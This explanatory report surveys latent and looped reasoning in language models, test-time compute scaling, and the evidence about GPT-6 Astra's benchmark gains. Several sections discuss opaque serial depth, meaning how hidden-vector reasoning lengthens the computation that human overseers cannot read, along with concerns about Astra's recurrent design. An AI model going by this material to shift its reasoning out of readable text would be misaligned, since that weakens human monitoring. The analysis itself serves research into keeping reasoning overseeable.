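Both the loop and the training target contributed. Without any target for the hidden positions, accuracy was 63.3%, about the same as the best earlier method. Fan and colleagues also trained separate models with two to six loops, which scored 14.6%, 23.2%, 52.6%, 68.1% and 70.0%. A model trained to answer immediately scored 38.3%, so part of the 29-point rise between three and four loops only makes up for how badly the design works with too few loops. The final score matches that of written reasoning but does not exceed it.

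It is unclear whether LOTUS would work for long reasoning. About 99% of GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer, so six blocks are enough, but a hard competition problem may need thousands of tokens. LOTUS also needs training solutions divided into steps. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the solutions in MATH are not divided this way, which rules out methods that match each thought to one step. The paper's own method, tested on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, does not need this matching. With the same Llama 3B model, it beat CODI by 3.7 points and SIM-CoT by 1.2 on average.

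*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the model refines random noise into a compressed version of a written solution. The model reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning on arithmetic tests in a quarter of the time. So far, the main benefit of hidden reasoning has been speed. In models of a few billion parameters, its accuracy on mathematics has at best roughly equalled that of written reasoning.

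### Keeping the words and adding the hidden state

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written tokens and sends the hidden state along with them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, mix the two into the next input:

next input = (W_H h) × σ(W_G e)

Here h is the final vector from the previous position and e is the vector of the token just written. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and × multiplies entry by entry, so the token sets how much of each part of the hidden state passes through. This mixing adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

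Training is harder because each input now depends on the previous position's result, so the model can't process all positions at once, which is what makes ordinary transformers fast to train. Wang and colleagues approximate the dependence with repeated passes over the text. The first pass is ordinary, and the next shifts every final vector one position to the right, mixes it with the token there and runs all the layers again. Their usual schedule gave 75% of training to one pass, 22% to two and 3% to three. Without the three-pass training, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

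The researchers trained models of 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, then tuned them to follow instructions. The table shows the version that used 1.5 times the ordinary training computation. MBPP is a programming test like HumanEval.

| Benchmark | Feedback off | Feedback on | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
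| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The first two columns use the same weights, so the gain of one to four points comes from the feedback itself. The comparison with the 400-billion-token model is less fair because that model used a third less computation.

If the hidden state carries intermediate results, the model should need fewer words. Before instruction tuning, the feedback often shortened the written reasoning when the prompt had no worked examples. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, but the gains in accuracy remained. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples, which came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, taught the model to write out every step again. They propose training the model on its own outputs instead but have not tried it. A later design, *Attention Latent Feedback*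 (2026), also sends back the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Some of the most striking claims for hidden reasoning concern tiny puzzle-solving networks that aren't language models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore company Sapient, describes a network of 27 million parameters with a slow module for planning and a fast module for details. It learned to solve hard Sudokus and mazes almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, without any written reasoning. It also scored 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark unrelated to ARC-Challenge. Each ARC-AGI task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid.

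The network works in rounds. In each round, the two modules update a hidden state several times, then produce a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If the score favours continuing, another round refines the draft. For training, the developers made up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating it, flipping it or swapping its colours.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on hidden tasks in August 2025. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports what happened when its researchers changed one part at a time.

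| Part | Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-module architecture | Ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points, and level with a single round |
| Repeated refinement | Two rounds instead of one | Up 13 points; eight rounds doubled the one-round score |
| Data augmentation | 300 altered copies of each task, or 30 | Close to the maximum with 300, within 4% of it with 30 |
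| Training tasks | Only the 400 evaluation tasks | 31% instead of 41% |

Refinement helped a lot and the architecture only a little, but most of the benefit of refinement came during training. When both were run for a single round, a model trained with up to 16 rounds scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one. It was also essential that training included the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not their test answers. At test time the model received only the new grid and a learned code for the task, so it had to store each task's rule in its weights and could not attempt a new task without more training.

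The Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with one network of two layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters, and the paper won first prize among the 2025 ARC Prize papers. As *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes it, the network f updates two hidden states in turn:

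z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x), several times

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L), once

Here x is the puzzle, z_H holds the current answer and z_L the working.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public version of the model that scored 40.0% by answering 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. With one attempt at the original puzzle it scored 29.3%, and with the wrong task code it scored zero. Voting mattered less in ARC Prize's tests of the larger model. The smaller model still scored 38.3% when stopped after the first of four refinement steps, so it does not appear to solve puzzles through a long hidden chain of reasoning. Its results show that a tiny network can learn a narrow set of puzzles very efficiently, but they are little evidence of whether a language model would gain from the same recursion.

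### Why hidden chains raise opaque serial depth

Looping all the layers *r* times multiplies opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between two readable points, by roughly *r*. Replacing written tokens with unreadable hidden vectors multiplies it by the number of unwritten steps, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and that number can be far larger than *r*.

| Computation between readable tokens | Approximate bound for Gemma 3 27B |
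|---|---|
| One forward pass | 11,700 |
| All layers looped four times | 47,000 |
| 1,000 hidden steps | 11.7 million |

The models tested so far are well short of the last row. Coconut used six thoughts, which take about as many passes as a model that loops a few times. LOTUS fixes the number of loops at six and adds blank positions instead, so its serial depth hardly grows as it replaces more reasoning. The concern is that nothing in Coconut's design limits its serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on serial depth, in terms of the model's size and the length of its text, when a model keeps unreadable memories from one query to the next.

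Hidden steps can be partly readable. In LOTUS, applying the ordinary output step to the hidden vectors recovers the correct token of the written solution at about 71% of positions, because training pushed the vectors towards the written steps. Training a model only to get answers right would not push them that way.

Every word the full-bandwidth transformer writes remains readable, and Wang and colleagues stress that the total sequential depth of writing an answer is no greater than before. But the hidden state can also carry computation from one forward pass to the next without going through the text. After 1,000 tokens, a chain of computation could have passed through 1,000 forward passes this way, so by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition the opaque depth is as large as Coconut's would be.

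The trained model seems to use little of that depth. Wang and colleagues used three passes over the whole text to rebuild the stored attention data for four saved solutions, which averaged 420 tokens. Information can travel only two tokens along the new route in three passes, but the rebuilt version predicted the same next token as the original at 99.88% of positions.

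## Reasoning written out at test time

Coconut reasoned for six hidden steps, while the strongest models now write many thousands of tokens on a single task. Each token requires another pass through the layers, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 1,000 times as many steps in sequence as one that answers immediately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to combine high total serial depth with low opaque serial depth, which written reasoning allows.

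### What a written token adds and loses

The model has to write out each intermediate result as text, so it must settle on one token even when it gives two continuations nearly equal probability. A long number may take several tokens, and much of the text around it only makes the sentences grammatical. So 1,000 tokens, each produced by its own forward pass, yield far fewer than 1,000 useful deductions.

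Each written token also adds a result at only one position. To climb eight levels in the list of who reports to whom, a model that writes out the chain needs about eight names, while path doubling needs only four rounds of parallel lookups. A looped transformer can spread these rounds over its passes. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of iterations. When that number is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, looped transformers can do more than written reasoning can.

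Writing out reasoning takes much less computation per sequential step than rerunning the layers. Running the layers a second time over a 1,000-token question takes 1,000 token-passes of computation but adds only one sequential pass, because the tokens are processed in parallel. With the same computation, a model can write 1,000 tokens, which gives 1,000 sequential passes, though this takes longer because chips handle parallel work faster.

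Given enough tokens, writing out reasoning removes the limits that a fixed number of layers imposes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers whose depth and numerical precision stay the same as the input grows. Without written reasoning, such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class even smaller than TC⁰, so it can't reliably decide whether most of a long string of bits are ones. With *T* written tokens, it can solve any problem that a logical circuit of *T* gates can solve, provided its vectors lengthen with the logarithm of the input's length.

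The model can evaluate the circuit one gate at a time. For each gate, attention fetches the input values from earlier in the text, the feed-forward step combines them, and the model writes a 0 or a 1. A circuit of 5,000 gates takes about 5,000 tokens, regardless of how many gates feed into one another. Extra layers don't seem to offer a shortcut for this kind of problem.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on modular addition, combining shuffles, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Modular addition has a parallel shortcut, and a single layer was enough for its simplest case. On the other three tasks, models that answered directly needed great depth or failed, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

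What a transformer can compute also depends on how many tokens it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a logarithmic number of tokens adds little, but that a number proportional to input length lets a model track card shuffles by writing the current order after each one. With a polynomial number of tokens, a model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time (the class P). The proofs assume idealised attention and slightly modified normalisation, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that polynomially long chains are probably impractical with a large model.

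### How training made long reasoning useful

A long chain of reasoning is useful only if the model can recover from its mistakes. If each step is right 99% of the time and any error makes the final answer wrong, a 100-step chain succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step chain 0.004% of the time. If the model notices and repairs nine in ten errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and the success rate rises to 90% for the 100-step chain and 37% for the 1,000-step chain.

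Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach a model to write out its reasoning without anyone writing an ideal solution. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. The model learns to double-check results or write more if attempts that do so succeed more often.

OpenAI's o1 made written-out reasoning prominent in 2024. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training itself added less than 20% to the computation used for training. Its estimates for other pairs of models range from one to 100 times, with a central figure of about ten.

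o1 combined additional training with longer reasoning, so its gain alone doesn't show how much each contributed. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the two for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its base model. Ord plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and used the plot to estimate its score with as few tokens as the older model. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the effect of training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. The table gives both in percentage points.

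| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had estimated that training and longer reasoning contributed roughly equally, crediting training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended thinking off. But even then the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of that gain came from longer reasoning. Both estimates also separate two effects that depend on each other. The extra tokens on MATH, up to 30 times as many, added 28 points because training had taught the model to use them, and neither analysis shows how the older model would have done with the same number of tokens.

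More reinforcement learning also raises scores, but apparently by less than the same proportional increase in tokens. Charts that OpenAI published with o1 show that 100 times as many tokens raised its score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord's *How well does RL scale?* infers that gaining 60 points from reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much of it. It also estimates that OpenAI's next model, o3, had ten times as much of this training as o1, and that this improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

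In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of its charts and that the slopes are based on a few data points. Training methods have probably improved since, and much of the effort has gone to extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that this training mainly works by letting models use longer outputs, and that it doesn't seem to add many steps within a forward pass.

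### Returns to a larger budget

The cleanest public measurements use the same weights and vary only how long the model works. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives results for the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026, on a mixed set of tests at five effort settings. The last two columns are calculated from the firm's figures. Cost covers only output tokens for the whole set of tests, at the list price of $50 per million.

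| Effort | Score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task | Output cost | Points gained per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | $515 | – |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | $910 | 11 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | $1,280 | 6 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | $1,615 | 0 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | $2,715 | 3 |

The gains in the last column shrink after the medium setting, so beyond that point the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the budget. The first nine extra points cost about $400 in output tokens and the last five about $1,800. With input tokens included, the maximum setting cost $6.24 per task. On an earlier version of the index, whose scores are not comparable, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost per task rose from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at maximum.

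Scores on harder benchmarks keep rising for longer as the token budget grows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, dated May 2025 to March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. These budgets include the input that a model rereads as it works, so they are not comparable with the output tokens above. The final column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

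| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
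| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench seems small only because the budget rose by just 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Accuracy on easy problems stops improving much sooner. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 was flat from 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced open models to stop or continue reasoning at set lengths. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones, and beyond 12,000 tokens extra reasoning lowered average accuracy. One reason may be that a model can abandon a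 correct answer, which McFadyen and colleagues saw most often on HealthBench.

Gains can look very different when researchers measure the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of its score. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. A 20-fold increase in tokens therefore gave a sevenfold increase in length, which is closer to a power law than to a logarithm.

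*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested nine models on problems set as diagrams. With every tenfold increase in tokens, the size of the answer that a model could get right half the time grew about 1,700-fold, though the uncertainty is large, from about 130-fold to 25,000-fold. In a separate test with fixed token limits, part of the gain came from more answers finishing within the limit.

These measurements are compatible with logarithmic scores. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows as the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so larger budgets bring longer tasks within reach. If a benchmark's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from minutes to days, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of solved tasks, and the score rises logarithmically. This trend then partly reflects the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's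 *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from using more compute to succeed at the same task, where Redwood expects returns to level off.

### Many attempts and teams of agents

A developer can also use tokens on parallel attempts at a problem, without lengthening any one chain of reasoning. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with 20 attempts and 99% with 100. Real attempts are less independent, because a model fails some problems every time.

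The developer also needs a way to recognise the right answer among many attempts. With an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, they can keep trying. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode solved almost no programming problems in one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, according to a study quoted by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Without a check, the usual methods are to take the most common answer or let another model choose. A 2024 study that METR also quotes found that, with either method, more attempts stop helping after several hundred. Taking the most common answer fails when that answer is wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

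McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as successful if any of them was correct. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but added only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the newest scored lower with the split budget, apparently because they made better use of one long run.

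Teams of agents combine both kinds of test-time computation, since one agent can build on another's results. But *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes agents that share a limited text window, where every message an agent reads leaves it less room to think.

The largest documented example is the team of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used its Codex tool to merge the best findings from each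 group.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about 13 million tokens per agent if this group did nearly all the work. The agents used an unreleased model with no public price, but the output would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

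The run shows that such a team can do research at this scale, but not how much the team's size contributed. OpenAI says the model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. It hasn't published a comparison with fewer agents or a weaker model. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a dispute over whether the models could have learned from two mathematicians' unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

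### What caused the jumps of 2024 and 2025

The main argument for test-time computation is that most of the gain disappears when the same model writes out less reasoning. Ord estimates that 45 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 49 extra points on Mock AIME depended on longer reasoning. Extra layers can't explain this, because the model has the same number of layers however long it reasons. Epoch AI's pairing of o1 with GPT-4o also implies that the two share a base model, and so have the same number of layers, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning training did not consistently change how many layers did useful work in the open models they measured.

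The strongest evidence that gains come from better models rather than larger token budgets is from 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, with less consistent savings in tokens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on one test of reasoning over long texts, models trained with about a tenth of the computation needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. Weaker models stop improving beyond some token budget.

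Better data is harder to separate from the other causes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pretraining data had also improved, the effect would appear in Ord's figures as a gain at equal tokens, and reasoning training would have contributed even less than estimated. DeepSeek's models show how the comparison can fail, because DeepSeek-V3, the obvious baseline for the reasoning model R1, had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1. Newer models may also have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training.

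The choice of benchmarks probably exaggerates the jump. Mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check, which makes them suitable for both reinforcement learning and testing. Epoch AI found almost no gain from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, and little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than five points, so the effect is broad, but those benchmarks also tend to have clear answers. Benchmarks that allow retries favour search even more. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and nine when they did not.

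Each explanation calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The same weights with different token limits |
| Reasoning training | The same model before and after this training, with equal tokens |
| Better base model | Two base models with the same reasoning training and token limit |
| Better data | The same design trained with and without the new data, tested on questions written later |
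| Benchmarks that reward search | The same models on tasks without a quick check, with one submission each |
| More layers or loops | Models of different depth with the same data, training computation and limit on written tokens |

Outsiders can make the first comparison for any model with an effort setting, and the second when they know which base model a company used. The others require new training runs, which only the developers can afford at frontier scale.

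## GPT-6 Astra and the competing explanations for its jump

Outsiders can't afford most of the training runs that would isolate what caused a jump in a frontier-scale model. For GPT-6 Astra, they have a news report about its design, OpenAI's replies to that report, and tests of the finished model.

### The report and OpenAI's replies

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the next day, the article also reported that OpenAI's approach resembles that of Huginn, which repeats a block of middle layers, and that the company limits its use of looping so that people can still read the written reasoning.

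Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X a few hours later. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which dates from 2023. Depth here means the longest chain of operations in one forward pass. Several other OpenAI researchers soon made similar statements.

Pachocki did not say whether Astra has loops, and his figure is hard to use because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the claim with invented figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, counting repeats. If GPT-4 did have 120 layers, "within a factor of two" would mean Astra runs between 60 and 240, counting repeats.

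To explain the jump, we would need to know how Astra's depth compares with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. If Sol had 60 layers and Astra 240, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. The two models could also have the same depth.

In a *Fortune* article on safety experts' concerns about Astra, Kahn (2026) treats it as established that the model uses loops and makes two claims that don't fit the research on other looped models. The first is that looped models match ordinary transformers with 50–90% less computing power, but comparisons at equal computation found savings of less than a fifth. The second is that a looped transformer writes nothing except its final answer. That describes a model like Coconut, which replaces written steps with hidden ones. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, and OpenAI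 has published excerpts of Astra's.

OpenAI's later statements in September added little about the design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, refers to "any architectural changes" without describing them. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on 6 September, discusses why models are improving but does not mention loops. According to Kahn, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture in the future.

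There is even less evidence about rival companies. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news story, relays a TechCrunch article, which cites a report by The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. This account is third-hand and covers only discussion of the technique, not its use.

These sources do not establish whether Astra has loops, which layers repeat, how many times they run, or whether OpenAI can change that number after training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four loops, but this is a guess based on Pachocki's statement.

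### Where Astra jumped and where it did not

OpenAI's launch announcement compares Astra with Sol and with models from other companies. The table gives scores in percent, except in the last row, which is an index of mixed tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8 | 99.9 | 30.2 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 | 52.6 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
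| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 41.4 | 31.4 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0 | 97.6 | 87.8 (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6 | 96.0 | 95.3 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Whether Astra was a step change depends on the test. It barely beat Sol on the mixed index and scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some benchmarks left little room for a jump, such as GPQA Diamond, where Sol had already scored about 95%. DeepSWE left room, but Astra gained only 1.4 points there.

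Astra is also not the only model to make a large jump on one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench Science, Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, a rise of 31 points. Astra's rise over Sol was 42 points. On ARC-AGI-3, however, no earlier model in OpenAI's table came close to Astra's score.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 harness preserved

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on its semi-private games, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it sees next.

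In the Standard harness, only what the model chooses to record in visible notes carries over from one part of a game to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses a conversation that becomes too long instead of discarding it.

ARC Prize calls the preserved reasoning "opaque" because ARC Prize can't see it. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' written reasoning from customers since o1, so "opaque" does not imply that Astra passes hidden vectors from one request to the next.

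| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The harness made a difference of 36 to 81 points at the same effort setting. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also took less than a third of the time and used about half the tokens. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning does not have to work out the rules of a game again.

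Preserved reasoning can't be the whole explanation, however. The model's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when it should have had little reasoning to preserve. The fuller record of the conversation probably accounts for much of that gain.

The headline comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% may therefore reflect a change of harness as well as a change of model. OpenAI notes that it ran Astra in a harness with two changed settings, which it says better match real use and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The note applies only to Astra. If Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so the harness does not explain the whole jump.

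On 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" in frontier models, but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

### Tests without written reasoning

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it solves half the time without a chain of thought. Estimates for the best models had been around three minutes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes in December 2025. *Think Fast* (2026), by Gould, Ward and colleagues, put GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, although the interval was very wide, from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

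The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics before release and, according to OpenAI, estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure, and that it had little time for testing.

The *Think Fast* team then ran Astra on 37 of its own benchmarks, which cover mathematics, puzzles, programming and other subjects. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they told the model to answer immediately, without planning or checking. OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

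To estimate a horizon, the researchers estimate how long each question takes a person and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *h* is the horizon, or the task length at which the success rate is 50%, and *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is reliable only if the tests include tasks that the model usually fails because they are long. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the suite has few long tasks. The fitted curve was therefore almost flat, and its 50% point had to be extrapolated beyond the data.

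The researchers tried several ways around the problem, including adding imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. The table covers the 31 short-answer benchmarks. Its third row gives the median of repeated estimates, and the other rows give the single best fit.

| Benchmarks included | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 real benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to beyond the range of the tests |
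| Real benchmarks plus ten imaginary ones of 2 to 96 hours | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Real benchmarks plus three imaginary ones of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Only real benchmarks that Astra had not saturated | 9 minutes | – |

The researchers conclude that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, consistent with AISI's estimate. One reader objected that the imaginary failures contradict the curve fitted to the real data. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to nearly perfect scores provides little information, and that Astra did poorly even on some short tasks, such as Sudoku, so it would surely fail some very long ones. The reply is reasonable, but it means that much of the precision in the 19-minute figure comes from the assumptions.

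Either way, Astra was well ahead of the forecast. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* had predicted horizons of about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra can do everything a person can do in half an hour of silent thought. With the ten imaginary benchmarks included, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only about 1.5 minutes. Across the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable estimate of their own, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task, and half were below three minutes.

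The raw scores show more directly where Astra improved. The table gives accuracy without written reasoning, in percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Predicting the results of program tests | 54 | 98 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| A-level exams, multiple choice | 81 | 89 |
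| KenKen | 3 | 15 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Many of the largest gains came on tasks that need several steps in order, and the gain was small on A-level questions, which rely more on knowledge. But Astra also gained little on Sudoku, which needs many steps. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers gave Astra a different prompt and one attempt per question, whereas earlier models had eight. The comparison also skips GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gains cover more than one release.

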